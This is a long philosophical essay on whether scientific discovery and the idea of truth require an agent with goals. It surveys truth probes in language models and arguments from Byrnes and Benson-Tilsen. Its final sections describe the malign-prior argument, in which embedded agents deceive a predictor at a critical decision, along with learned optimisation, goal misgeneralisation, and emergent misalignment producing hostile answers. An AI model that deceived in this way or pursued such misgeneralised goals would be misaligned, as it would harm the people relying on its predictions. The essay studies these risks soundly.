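Some problems in Deutsch's sense don't require anyone to have a goal about the world. An astronomer whose calculations disagree with her observations has a problem, and curiosity alone could lead her to work on it.

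Karl Popper, the philosopher whose account of knowledge Deutsch largely follows, argued that a problem can exist without anyone being aware of it. In "Epistemology Without a Knowing Subject", a 1967 lecture he reprinted in *Objective Knowledge* (1972), he distinguished physical things and states of mind from the objective contents of thought, which include theories, arguments and problems. He argued that people invented the sequence of counting numbers, but had to discover its unintended consequences. These included the prime numbers and questions about them, such as whether every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes (Goldbach's conjecture). He also held that a book of logarithms printed by a computer would contain knowledge even if nobody read it.

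If Popper is right, a proof of Goldbach's conjecture would be correct whether or not anyone wanted it, and a program without any interests could check it. Discovery then doesn't *logically* require an agent on the grounds that problems do. But this doesn't explain how anyone finds the proof, and Popper himself thought that theories and problems affect the physical world only through minds. Most problems that exist in his sense are also not worth solving. Whether the digit of pi in position 10³⁰ is a 7 is as objective a question as whether Goldbach's conjecture is true, and somebody or something has to choose which one to work on.

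### Right and wrong without a goal

Sutton thinks that a system without a goal has no basis for such a choice, or for any other. "Without a goal, there's no sense of right or wrong or better or worse," he says in *Richard Sutton*, an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He is criticizing language models, which learn what a person said in some situation and, in ordinary use, get no feedback on whether they said the right thing. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he describes the view that minds need goals as the ordinary one, and says people have departed from it only recently.

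Sutton also calls having a goal the essence of intelligence, which would make agency logically required for anything intelligent. But he concedes much of the case for non-agentic discovery. When Patel suggests that language models have the goal of predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word), Sutton replies that this is not a goal, because predicting the tokens doesn't influence them. Yet he says that someone who models the world has a ground truth, because they can make a prediction and see what happens. So by his own account, a system can be right or wrong without trying to change anything. He also accepts that a mathematical system can have the goal of finding a proof, which is no more a goal about the world than winning at chess is. His argument supports the need for some standard of better and worse that continues to apply while the system learns.

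The standard could also belong to someone else. Sutton quotes the computer scientist John McCarthy's definition of intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. A commenter on *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Richard Sutton* replied that the goals need not be the agent's own, and that an intelligent servant is quite conceivable. But a servant who runs errands is still an agent in the relevant sense, so the reply is strongest for a machine that only does the computing.

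Silver and Sutton's claim is closer to "required given feasible resources". They argue that imitating people probably cannot produce superhuman intelligence in many important areas, because new theorems and technologies lie beyond anything people have written down. Rewards from human judges do not solve this, since a system trained on them cannot discover strategies that the judges fail to appreciate. Such a system needs *grounded* rewards, which come from the environment itself, such as the measured strength of a new material. In their historical example, an AI trained on human thought from 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical event in terms of spirits, and one trained on the thought of 300 years ago would have used Newton's mechanics. To get past each stage, people had to form hypotheses, run experiments and revise their principles.

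The historical argument is a good argument for grounding, but a system can be grounded without being rewarded for changing the world. The observations that counted against Newton's mechanics would also have raised the error of a system trained only to predict them. Reward also directs discovery by making some discoveries worth more than others, and Silver and Sutton's examples differ in whether the rewarded goal concerns the real world. Rewarding tensile strength in a materials simulator sets a goal only within the simulator, whereas rewarding lower carbon dioxide in the atmosphere sets a goal for the real world, which a powerful system might meet by shutting down industries that people need.

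Their examples of past discovery, AlphaZero and AlphaProof, had no such goals. They acknowledge that AlphaZero and similar agents did not progress from closed problems with precisely defined rewards to open-ended ones. The claim that agents acting in the real world will do so is therefore a forecast, though a reasonable one. The position paper *General Intelligence Requires Reward-based Pretraining* (2025) goes further and calls for training on reward from the start, partly because the leading language models of the time struggled to write simple programs, such as sorting a list, in languages with unfamiliar syntax.

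### Choosing which ideas to keep

The alignment researcher Steven Byrnes agrees that the most powerful AI will consist of reinforcement learning agents but is far more worried about it. In *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025), he strongly disputes that anyone knows how to make such agents follow human commands or care about human welfare. A later post, *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), explains why he thinks discovery leads to agents of this kind.

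Byrnes argues that a system that chose its actions at random would almost never invent a new scientific paradigm, so something has to explain how a successful system finds the right actions. He thinks only two explanations work in practice. Either the system imitates skilled people, or it uses *consequentialism*, by which he means having desires about what happens in the future and searching for actions that fulfil them. He argues that imitation will never take a system far beyond what people have already done, whereas humanity invented language, science and industry with nobody to copy.

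In the comments, Byrnes asks whether millions of language models, sealed in a box with a virtual world for the equivalent of thousands of years, would make the sort of scientific progress that humanity has. They would need some way of deciding which half-formed ideas to keep. If they kept whatever seemed right, Byrnes expects that errors would build up until the whole system went badly wrong. He concludes that the selection has to be grounded in consequentialism. This is a claim about what works in practice, so it amounts to saying that such progress requires agency given feasible resources.

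Byrnes is right to worry about errors. If each new idea builds on the one before and one in a hundred is wrong, a chain of 500 ideas has less than a 1% chance of being sound throughout. A check that caught nine errors out of ten would raise the chance to about 61%. But the check could be a proof checker for mathematics, or a comparison of predictions with events for the physics of the virtual world. Neither check involves a desire about how that world turns out. Byrnes uses "consequentialist" broadly enough to include AIs that play chess or design chips, and he is happy for people to have such AIs. Open-ended discovery may well need consequentialism in that broad sense, since it needs a search against some criterion, but the box example does not show that it needs goals about the world.

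Checking ideas is probably easier than choosing which ones to pursue. Each idea takes time to consider, and the system cannot pursue them all. A line of reasoning with ten steps and ten options at each step has ten billion possible versions. Prediction error alone is a poor guide, because a learner that always turned to whatever it predicted worst would end up watching static on a screen. The system could instead favour topics on which its predictions were improving, or thoughts like those that had led to proofs before. These are preferences about thoughts, so a system could have them without having goals about the world. It is unknown whether they would keep the box productive for thousands of years. People rely on a sense of which questions matter, and that sense depends a good deal on what they want from the world.

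One commenter on Byrnes's post objected that reinforcement learning is a growing share of language model training, so imitation may explain less of what the models can do than he thinks. The commenter also asked why a model couldn't imitate the process by which people invent things, along with the social instincts that stop most people from being ruthless. Such a system would have goals, but they would be human-like. Byrnes answered that language models are good at imitating a person as he is today, and the same person after a month of studying category theory, but not at imitating how he changes over that month, at least not well enough to learn a completely different subject in the same way.

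In *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* (2026), Byrnes leaves open whether engineers could get around this with a program that repeatedly gathers new data and retrains the model on it. If that worked, he says, the learning would come from the loop and not from imitation. Such a loop could be a fixed procedure, but somebody would still have to write the rule for selecting the data. On Byrnes's view, no rule will work for long unless it selects ideas by their consequences.

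## How a mind could come by the idea of truth

To judge whether the idea of truth in general needs an agent to discover it, as Benson-Tilsen suggested it might, it helps to separate three achievements:

- *Registering* truth means having internal states that differ for true and false statements.
- *Using* truth means letting that difference affect further reasoning.
- *Investigating* truth means taking truth in general as a subject and having ideas about it.

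Suppose a clerk blushes, without noticing, whenever she reads a false statement in a loan application. She registers truth. If a false statement also makes her trust the rest of the application less, she uses truth. If she starts to wonder what all true statements have in common, or whether some truths could never come to light, she is investigating truth.

Benson-Tilsen's question is about investigating, whereas nearly all the experiments are about registering and using. *Grounding Without Corrective Control* (2026) similarly separates getting things right, which depends on perception, testimony and instruments, from the word "true", which may have only a thin logical role. A mind could be very good at getting things right without having any such word.

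Adopting the idea of truth might also change a mind a great deal. Benson-Tilsen remarks that once a mind makes a habit of rejecting inconsistent sets of statements, the statements it accepts take on a different kind of meaning.

### Why truth might belong to agents

In "Facts and Propositions" (1927), the philosopher Frank Ramsey considered a chicken that avoids a certain kind of caterpillar after unpleasant experiences with them. One could say that the chicken believes these caterpillars are poisonous, and that its belief is true if avoiding them is useful, that is, if they are poisonous. Later philosophers developed this into the view that a belief is true under whatever conditions would make actions based on it succeed. On this view, truth makes sense only for something that acts and wants things.

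However, Ramsey's chicken has true beliefs without any idea of truth, so the argument applies most directly to registering and using. It could be extended, because an agent that reviews its failures has a reason to distinguish being weak or unlucky from being wrong, and "wrong" applies to beliefs about anything. But a weather forecaster with no interest in the weather could also separate bad luck from a bad model by looking at her record. In *Still no Lie Detector for LLMs*, a post about their work on language models, the philosophers Ben Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann say that we should often expect systems to track the truth to accomplish other goals, and accurate forecasting could be one of those goals.

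Donald Davidson argued in "Thought and Talk" (1975) and "Rational Animals" (1982) that having beliefs requires understanding that a belief can be true or mistaken, and that this understanding comes only from communication. Two creatures react to the same thing and to each other's reactions. When their reactions differ, each can distinguish how the thing seems from how it is. A creature alone could change its responses, but on Davidson's view nothing would make the earlier response an error about a particular object.

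Many people reject Davidson's conclusion that animals without language have no beliefs, but his argument is more plausible as an account of where the idea of error comes from. That account involves agency, because speakers intend to affect their listeners. The discoverer may not have to take part in the conversations, though; as with experiments, other people's might be enough. Someone who reads a transcript in which one hunter says "deer", another says "no, dog", and both then look again has a record of the shared object and both reactions.

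Huw Price's "Truth as Convenient Friction" (2003) considers a community with no idea of truth. Its members might criticise one another for insincerity or for ignoring their own evidence. But when two of them disagreed, neither would think that one of them must be wrong, just as two people can disagree about whether coffee tastes better than tea without thinking that either is mistaken. Treating truth as a shared standard makes disagreement something to resolve. Shields's *Truth from the Agent Point of View* (2023) defends a related account, on which inquirers treat their claims as answerable to a shared target independent of any individual's or community's perspective.

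Goals alone don't lead to the idea of truth. Cats have goals, act on the world and learn from their mistakes, but as far as anyone can tell they have never thought about truth. Humans differ from cats partly in having language and correcting one another, so Davidson and Price seem closer than Ramsey to explaining how people came to investigate truth. People also have practical reasons to settle disagreements, for example when two villagers who both have to cross a bridge disagree about whether it is safe.

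### Definitions without goals

Other accounts of truth do not mention goals, actions or communities. W. V. Quine, in *Philosophy of Logic* (1970), treated "true" as a device for generalising. Calling the sentence "Snow is white" true adds nothing to saying that snow is white. But someone needs a word like "true" to endorse everything a witness said without repeating it, or to affirm every sentence of the form "p or not p" at once.

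Alfred Tarski (1933) showed how to define truth for a formal language by working up from its parts. For example, a language might have two simple sentences, "Ann is tall" and "Bob is tall", along with "and" and "not". "Ann is tall" is true if and only if Ann is tall, and likewise for Bob. A sentence joined by "and" is true if and only if both parts are true, and a sentence with "not" in front is true if and only if the rest is not true. These rules determine whether each sentence in the language is true. Tarski also proved that a consistent formal language rich enough for arithmetic cannot define its own truth, so the definition has to be given in a richer language.

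A definition can make no mention of goals even if nobody would look for it without a goal. A system that deals with sentences one at a time has no use for Quine's device. The theorem enumerator, which prints everything its axioms imply, might eventually print Tarski's definition if its axioms were strong enough, but it would not mark the definition as more important than any other line.

A program searching for better mathematics might adopt the idea of truth because it is useful in proofs. Suppose we add to ordinary arithmetic a predicate meaning "is a true sentence of arithmetic", give it Tarski's rules, and allow it in proofs by induction. We can then argue that the axioms are true, that each step of a proof leads from truths to truths, and that every theorem is therefore true. Since "0 = 1" is not true, it is not a theorem, so arithmetic is consistent. Arithmetic cannot prove this without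 the new predicate, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, unless it is inconsistent. The predicate also makes some proofs of older theorems far shorter.

A program that searches for short proofs could therefore arrive at a general notion of truth because it helps shorten them, without having any goals about the outside world. The program would need to be able to add predicates and axioms, and it would need some standard for choosing them, since adding "0 = 1" as an axiom would shorten every proof. It would also find only the concept of truth in arithmetic, which is narrower than truth in general.

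### What a predictor gains by tracking truth

A system that only predicts text could treat assertions as Price's imaginary community does. If one newspaper reports that a bridge is open and another reports that it is closed, the system can learn what each tends to print without determining which is right. However, determining which is right can sometimes improve its predictions.

Suppose a source is equally likely to be reliable, in which case 90% of its statements are true, or unreliable, in which case 50% are. Before reading anything, a predictor should give the next statement a 70% chance of being true. After three true statements, the chance that the source is reliable is

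0.9³ / (0.9³ + 0.5³) ≈ 0.85,

so the chance that the next statement is true rises to 0.85 × 0.9 + 0.15 × 0.5, or about 84%. If one of the three had been false, the chance would have fallen to about 66%. Now suppose the source's next sentence begins "The capital of Peru is". A predictor that knows the usual answer should give "Lima" a probability of about 84% after three true statements and 66% if one was false. It gets better scores by keeping track of the truth of what it has read, although its training never mentions truth.

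The gain depends on true statements tending to appear together. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) looked for this pattern in 2,913 news articles, in which annotators had labelled about 2% of the event mentions as certainly false. Two mentions from the same article were both certainly false about twice as often as chance would predict. This is limited evidence, because such labels record whether the article presents an event as having happened. If an article correctly says that a minister did not resign, the resignation can be labelled false even though the statement is true. Still, errors are very likely more common in conspiracy forums than in encyclopaedias.

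### How a small network learns the difference

Ravfogel and colleagues then built an artificial dataset in which truth was the only cue that could help with prediction. Each training example has four tokens that form two subject-attribute pairs, such as "France Paris Japan Tokyo". Every subject has one correct attribute. In a fraction ρ of the examples both attributes are correct, and in the rest both are random. A network can therefore predict the last token better if it works out whether the first pair is true. The data contain no word for truth, and the false examples don't differ in style from the true ones.

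With a very large number of possible attributes, this information is worth

H(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ)

bits per example. That is a full bit when half the examples are true, but only about 0.08 bits when 99% are.

They analysed a very simple transformer, the type of network used in language models, with a single layer. Training leads it to the following method:

1. It memorises the usual attribute of each subject, so that "France" adds a signal for Paris.
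2. It also learns links that work in the other direction and with opposite signs. "France" now contributes *plus Paris, minus France*, and "Paris" contributes *plus France, minus Paris*.
3. It combines the contributions of the first two tokens. For "France Paris" they cancel out. For "France Lima" they leave *plus Paris, minus France, plus Peru, minus Lima*.
4. The network's internal state is a list of numbers, or vector, and because of these leftovers it is longer after a false pair than after a true one.
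5. A standard step called normalisation rescales every vector to the same length. This shrinks the longer vector more, so the remaining signals are weaker after a false pair.

For example, suppose each leftover has size 1 and everything else in the vector has length 3. The total length is then 3 after a true pair and √(9 + 4), or about 3.6, after a false one. After rescaling, the signal for Tokyo is about 20% stronger if the first pair was true. After a false pair, the leftover signal for Paris also competes with the signal for Tokyo. The network therefore assigns "Tokyo" a higher probability after "France Paris" than after "France Lima". Normalisation also lets a simple classifier separate the true and false cases with a flat boundary.

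Ravfogel and colleagues next trained a network in which every part could change, using 512 subjects, 512 attributes and data that were 99% true. It memorised the pairs within about 1,000 batches of examples, but the true and false cases became separable only after about 7,500 batches, or roughly a million examples, when the change came suddenly. At about the same time, the network began lowering its confidence in the usual answer after a false pair. Unlike the simpler network, it did not learn the separation when every training example was true. Small networks trained on pairs of ordinary English sentences went through the same stages.

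This network registers truth and makes a little use of it, though it has no goals about the world. The result does not depend on human talk about truth either, because the artificial data contained none. But "true" here means only that a subject appears with its most frequent attribute, and the network uses the difference between true and false pairs only to adjust its confidence in the next attribute. In the terms used earlier, it barely possesses the distinction. It could not state that "France Lima" is false, or apply the distinction to anything except pairs of this kind.

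### Looking for truth inside language models

Researchers look for similar differences in large language models by training a *probe*, a simple classifier that takes as input the numbers a model computes while processing a statement. If a probe can separate true statements from false ones with a flat boundary, researchers say the model has a truth *direction*.

In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) looked for such a direction without telling the probe which statements were true. They paired each question with the answers "yes" and "no", and trained the probe to give the two versions probabilities that added up to about 1 without both being close to one half. On average, this method was about 4% more accurate than asking the model directly. In *How Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision Fits Into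 a Broader Alignment Scheme*, Burns explained that he thought it could work because networks tend to learn features that help with their task, and truth is a feature with useful structure of its own.

But many other features have that structure too. Farquhar and colleagues, in *Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery* (2023), proved that a probe can satisfy the consistency requirement perfectly by tracking an arbitrary feature. When they added "banana" or "shed" at random to the end of each question, the method often found the added word rather than the right answer.

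Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark (2023) used labelled statements, such as "The city of Paris is in France", and found directions that transferred to statements on other topics. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compares their results with those of a classifier given only the wording. Probes trained on both "larger than" and "smaller than" sentences about numbers were 97% accurate on sentences about Spanish–English translation, compared with 49% from wording alone, so the probes had clearly found more than a pattern of words. However, when Marks and Tegmark trained on "larger than" sentences alone and tested on "smaller than" ones, accuracy was 55% in a model with 70 billion parameters and only 7% in one with 13 billion, which means that the smaller model's probe almost always got the answer backwards.

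Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, reported that earlier probes failed to generalise "in very basic ways". One probe did badly on statements with "not" added. Levinstein and Herrmann also argued that, for conceptual reasons, such methods are unlikely to work even if language models have beliefs.

*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) helps to explain the mixed results. It probed every layer of four models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. A probe's score is how often it ranks a random true statement above a random false one, so 0.5 is guessing and 0 means every pair is ranked backwards. In the main model, a probe trained on simple statements about cities scored almost perfectly on such statements from the fourth layer, but in layers 4 to 10 it scored about 0 on their negated versions. By the middle layers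 it did well on both. So the early layers seem to combine truth with whether the sentence contains "not", and the model separates them later.

But the middle layers did not contain one direction for every kind of truth. A probe trained on statements that required counting, such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany" followed by five cities, scored 0.82 on that task. A probe trained on similar statements about two cities scored only 0.57 on it. Asking the model to judge correctness also changed the directions considerably. According to *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026), negation and a change of text collection also make probes fail in medical question answering, while a change between formal and informal language mostly doesn't.

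Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, came closer to testing truth in general. They tested a 70-billion-parameter model on five kinds of truth: definitional, empirical, logical, fictional (such as "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor") and ethical. Probes trained on any one kind transferred well to the others. But these probes scored about 0.55, little better than guessing, when the model changed its answer to please a user who claimed expertise, or when an instruction to act dishonestly made true statements less expected than false ones. A single probe trained on all the data worked well in every case.

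Training one probe on every domain makes it hard to tell where its generality comes from. The researchers chose which examples to label "true" in each domain, and the probe could succeed by adding together several narrower detectors, as Ying and colleagues themselves suggest. But combined detectors can't fully explain why a probe trained on facts about the world works on statements about novels. That transfer is good evidence that the model represents something shared by several kinds of truth.

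To test whether the model also uses what it registers, researchers change its internal states. Ravfogel and colleagues found that, in a model with 8 billion parameters, the correct ending to a statement was about 4.5 times less likely after two false sentences than after two true ones. Pushing the model's states in the "true" direction, using examples of the same relation, tended to make the correct ending more likely again. Ying and colleagues tried narrow and general directions on a different test of factual questions, in a model of the same size. Most of the narrow directions increased the odds of the correct answer over a wrong one, by about 5% on average, while the general direction reduced them by about 7%. These effects are small, but they suggest that the model's answers depend more on particular kinds of truth than on truth in general.

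Ying and colleagues also compared models before and after the further training that turns them into chat assistants. In the model with 70 billion parameters, probes trained on four of the five kinds of truth (all but the ethical) scored 0.74 before this training and 0.62 after it at detecting answers that the model had changed to please someone. So the model trained only to predict text had the more unified encoding, the opposite of what one would expect if a general encoding of truth came from training on goals. But even 0.74 is weak, and pleasing users is an unusual goal because it can reward saying false things.

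### Truth, agreement and plausibility

A model trained only on text can learn what people consistently say without learning what is true. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tried to separate the two using mathematical problems that appeared twice in the training data, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. A model that only copied these frequencies would give the correct solution the same probability as all possible wrong solutions combined.

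When the errors were random, a model with 86 million parameters gave 59% of this probability to the correct solution. When the wrong solutions all followed a single false rule, models of that size and smaller showed no preference for the correct one. Most of his other tests with consistent errors had the same result, including tests of models with up to about 3 billion parameters. In a test using Wikipedia text, he replaced every "France" with "Japan" and every "Paris" with "Tokyo", and made other consistent changes. Again, the models did not favour the originals. One false rule of a different design was an exception, which he could not explain.

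Krestnikov worked alone with small models and artificial data, and he withdrew some earlier conclusions after improving his measurements. But the main result makes sense. Random errors are hard to predict, so a predictor does somewhat better by favouring the truth, but a consistent falsehood may be just as predictable. A predictor whose data contain two consistent stories equally often is like Price's imaginary community, where nothing makes the disagreement matter. Instrument readings or other data from the world could provide the missing friction if one story predicted them better.

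A model can also track plausibility instead of truth. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave models examples of obviously true and obviously false claims, such as "The Renaissance began in Japan". They then asked about claims that sound wrong but are right, such as that a day on Mercury lasts longer than its year, and claims that sound right but are wrong. As training continued, the models repeatedly switched between following what was true and what merely sounded true. Wen and colleagues think that general methods compete with shallow ones for limited capacity, and that recent training data may determine which prevails. On this view, larger models are steadier on easy tasks but still switch on harder ones. So training may not lead steadily to tracking truth, even though prediction rewards it.

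### A world without the word "true"

Large language models learned to discuss truth from people who already had the idea, so their fluency doesn't show that a predictor could have come up with it. The same problem affects the general directions that Ying and colleagues found, since a model may group true statements together partly because people do. Removing the word "true" from the training text would not be enough, because "mistake", "lie", "really" and "no, it isn't" all express part of the idea. Training only on old text would not be enough either, since people were writing about truth long before there was enough text to train a large model.

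A better test would use a much richer artificial world than Ravfogel and colleagues did. It might have places, animals, tools and weather, with many simulated speakers who make claims about them in an invented language. Some speakers would be careful, some careless and some consistently wrong about one subject. The records would include instrument readings as well as claims, so a popular falsehood would sometimes conflict with the readings. No speaker would say whether another was right. A language model should not write the claims, because it could bring in human habits of talking about truth.

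The system would learn to predict these records. It could also invent new words and define them, at a small cost per word, and keep any that made its predictions better or its explanations shorter. Nothing in its training would reward it specifically for a word meaning "true". Researchers would then check the three achievements separately:

- For registering, they would train a probe on claims about weather and test it on negated claims about animals, including popular falsehoods. It would have to do better than probes based on wording or on how often speakers agree.
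- For using, they would change the internal states that the probe reads and see whether the system then trusted a speaker less about other subjects too.
- For investigating, they would look for a single invented word that applied to claims about anything, and see whether the system went on to examine it. It might work out that a claim and its negation cannot both have the property, or ask whether claims about the property can have it themselves.

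The last check should include problems that the system didn't invent the word to solve, since possessing an idea means being able to reuse it. A system might have invented the word to predict speakers, then found that it also helped to organise proofs.

To learn whether agency matters, researchers could train three systems in the same world with equal amounts of computation. The first would only predict. The second would also choose which records to read, based on how much its predictions were improving. The third would control a body in the simulated world and need to find food. If either of the first two invented and examined the idea of truth, agency about the world could not be logically required for it. If the third did so with a tenth of the computation the others needed, agency would look like the easier route, at least in that world. If only the third did so, the result would support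 the claim that agency is required given those resources, though a better design for the other two could still overturn it.

The designers could easily give away the answer by accident. For example, if each speaker were equally reliable on every subject, the design would come close to supplying a single category of true claims. The designers would have to try worlds in which reliability varied by subject and truth was only one of many patterns worth naming. They might also fail to recognise a success, because the system's concept could overlap with truth without matching it. The system might treat a claim that nobody could ever check as neither having the property nor lacking it. Some philosophers view truth in much the same way, so it would be unfair to count that as a failure.

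## The argument that new understanding brings agency with it

A search that starts without goals may acquire them. In October 2022, a few months before he asked about non-agent routes to discovery, Benson-Tilsen gave several reasons to expect new understanding to bring new agency with it. His arguments vary widely in strength, so they are best judged separately.

### Relying on what one does not understand

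Benson-Tilsen thinks any understanding is only useful if it produces predictions, plans or recommendations for parts of the mind that lack it, and that this gives it some control over those parts. Suppose one part of a farm-management program understands soil chemistry and another part orders fertiliser. The ordering part can't use the chemistry directly. It needs a result, such as "40 kilograms per hectare", and it can't check whether that figure is neutral.

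A mind can check its understanding by working it out again. For example, it could confirm Kirchhoff's laws, which govern currents and voltages in circuits, by measuring circuits or by reasoning about electrons. Benson-Tilsen replies that this takes a lot of work, and that an idea may contain free choices that spot checks don't catch. The reply is weaker where answers are hard to find but easy to check. Finding the factors of 8,633 by hand takes many divisions, but one multiplication confirms that 89 × 97 is right. A recommendation about which research to fund can't be checked this way.

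But even unchecked control is not agency. An out-of-date map can send a driver into a river without preferring that outcome. Benson-Tilsen identifies a channel through which a system with goals could influence whoever relies on it, but the goals would have to come from something other than that channel.

### Ideas that call on a mind

Benson-Tilsen next argues that an idea means something only within a mind that can apply it. Nobody can understand compactness in topology without understanding related notions, such as closed and bounded sets. Using some ideas also takes general mental abilities. The advice "ask an easier related question" is useful only to something that can pose questions and investigate them. If Alice sees Bob shuffling along with his eyes closed and his arms out, she can make sense of this by asking how she would walk in his place, so she uses her own agency to understand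 him. Benson-Tilsen concludes that understanding needs a mind, and since he holds that minds come from agency, new understanding comes with agency.

The step from mind to agency is the weak one in Benson-Tilsen's argument, because he assumes it. A lemma in a library of formal proofs gets its context from the definitions it uses and the theorems that rely on it, and none of these has goals. The agency also doesn't have to be new. He grants that when a person has an idea and works it into her thinking, the agency is hers and stays roughly the same. More often, he says, people learn from others, whose agency is new to them. He thinks new understanding must bring new agency when it arrives faster than existing agents can absorb it, at least if anyone or anything is to use it. That is a reason to worry about how people will use discoveries that come this fast, but it doesn't show that an agent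 has to make them.

He also argues that ideas need a mind to extend them to new cases. In the 1920s, physicists studying beta decay, a form of radioactivity, found that some of the energy seemed to vanish. Niels Bohr was willing to give up the conservation of energy in such cases. Wolfgang Pauli proposed in 1930 that an undetected particle, now called the neutrino, carried away the missing energy. Pauli was right, but physicists could not have settled the question from the existing idea of energy alone.

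Sometimes a fixed rule is enough to extend an idea. Suppose a program knows how to multiply positive numbers and has to extend multiplication to negative ones while keeping the old laws. Since 1 + (−1) = 0, it must have

0 = (−1) × (1 + (−1)) = −1 + (−1) × (−1),

so (−1) × (−1) has to be 1. The program needs a criterion, which is to keep the old laws, but no goals about the world. Pauli's case was harder because he had to decide which law to keep, and to imagine a particle that nobody had observed. Extending an idea like this is itself discovery, and it takes investigation. But investigation involves choosing questions, which a system might do without preferring one state of the world to another.

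### Searches that find searchers

Benson-Tilsen's most direct argument about discovery concerns people who run a program to find solutions they don't understand themselves. For harder problems, the program has to find more understanding that wasn't in the problem statement. He argues that the more it finds, the more likely it is to have found something that can keep finding understanding, perhaps without limit. Anything that can do that is a mind, and minds have agency.

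A search that favours short programs might find a program that itself searches, because a general problem-solver can be shorter than a list of answers. Suppose that recording the answer to each problem takes 100 bits and that a general problem-solver takes a million. The solver is then shorter than the list once there are more than 10,000 problems. The search will therefore tend to select the solver if the set of problems is large enough and it can find the solver at all. However, a general solver might be like a chess engine, with no goals outside the problems people give it.

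### Agents inside a universal predictor

Solomonoff induction, which considers every possible program as a hypothesis, is an extreme case of such a search. *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* (2025) gives its starting point, the universal prior, which assigns a string of bits x the probability

M(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)),

where the sum runs over every program p whose output begins with x, and ℓ(p) is the length of p in bits. A program that is ten bits longer than another therefore gets about a thousandth of its weight. To find the chance that the next bit is 1, the predictor divides M(x followed by 1) by M(x). This rule contains no goals.

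In 2016 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued that agents might nevertheless come to control the predictions. Xu (2020), in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, explains the argument roughly as follows:

1. The prior counts a program's length but ignores its running time. A program that simulates a whole universe from simple laws can be shorter than one that describes a single person and her surroundings.
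2. Some simple universes would produce life and eventually civilisations with goals. Xu guesses that 10 to 1,000 bytes would be enough to specify one. By the time the predictor faced an important decision, it would have taken in at least a million bytes of relevant information.
3. A civilisation that found its own physics to be very simple could infer that programs simulating it carry weight in predictors elsewhere.
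4. It could then make its universe's output match another world's data until an important decision came up, and give a false prediction at that point.

The program contains no instructions to mislead anyone, so the deception doesn't make it longer. Xu compares this to a programming language in which programmers must type every character ten times, except inside quotation marks. The shortest way to write most programs would be to put ordinary code in quotation marks and add one command to run it. Any safety features of the outer language would then make no difference.

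It is unclear whether the civilisation could know which part of its universe the program reads as output. In the discussion of *Response to what does the universal prior actually look like*, a critic imagines 80 output instructions with three options each, which gives 3⁸⁰ possibilities. He argues that no amount of intelligence improves a guess made without evidence. Christiano replies that the civilisation could ignore the many output rules it cannot control and target many of the others at once, for instance by controlling the highest-energy events in its universe. He adds that a program that reads from one specific camera on Earth also needs a complicated output rule.

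A more serious difficulty is that nobody can compute the universal prior. It also depends on which machine runs the programs, as *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) explains. The blogger nostalgebraist, in *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* (2024), infers that a civilisation inside a program could not simulate anyone who used the prior, and at best could simulate people who used a practical substitute. But a practical method would favour fast programs, and a program that simulates galaxies before it predicts anything is extremely slow. One commenter replied that real prediction methods are rarely as efficient as possible, so they might still find a more efficient predictor inside themselves, which could have goals.

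In *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, Wyeth (2025) came to take the argument more seriously. Solomonoff induction does not assume that its data come from a device built to make predictions; they could come from the inside of a star. A program for our universe therefore needs extra bits to specify the right device, whereas a civilisation's choice to simulate only important decision-makers already supplies most of that information. Wyeth still guesses that the prior is probably not malign in practice, because the other civilisation would have to combine simple physics, early intelligent life, a great deal of spare computation and a strong interest in other universes.

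The predictor's total error is also limited. Over any amount of data, its error in bits can exceed that of any program it considers by at most roughly that program's length. A commenter on Wyeth's post notes that a similar limit holds for a version with restricted running time. But the limit doesn't depend on how important each mistake is. A program that always gives definite predictions loses all its weight after one false prediction, but if that prediction leads to an irreversible decision, the civilisation inside the program may not need any further influence.

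Christiano's argument is a good reason not to assume that if a prediction rule has no goals, its parts have none either. It is weak evidence about searches that are practical to run, because it depends on ignoring running time.

### Learned optimisation

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) raised a similar concern about neural networks in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. Training is a search for network settings that score well, and they argued that the resulting network might itself search among outputs or plans for the ones that do best on an objective it represents internally. A small network cannot memorise the route through every maze, but it might have room for a procedure that solves any of them. They also suggested that penalising long running times would make learned search less likely, much as a preference for fast programs weakens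 Christiano's argument.

Their main worry was that the network's objective might differ from the one its designers trained it on. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent on a video game in which a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the end. This shows that training can produce the wrong aim, but the agent had learned from rewards, and its aim applied only within a game.

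There is little evidence about goals that arise without any reward training, partly because goals are hard to detect. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) says that no established method can reliably attribute goals to agentic systems. The researchers studied a language model moving through a grid towards a target. Its internal states contained a rough map of its own position and the target's, and its actions were broadly consistent with that map. But the researchers had chosen the target, so the experiment does not show whether a model would form a goal of its own.

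Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, came closer to a test. They trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of computer code with hidden security flaws, using ordinary next-token prediction without rewards. On selected questions unrelated to code, the model then gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, such as saying that AI should enslave humans. So prediction training can change a model's apparent values far beyond the subject of the examples. But GPT-4o had already had reward training, and hostile answers do not establish that a model would pursue hostile ends.

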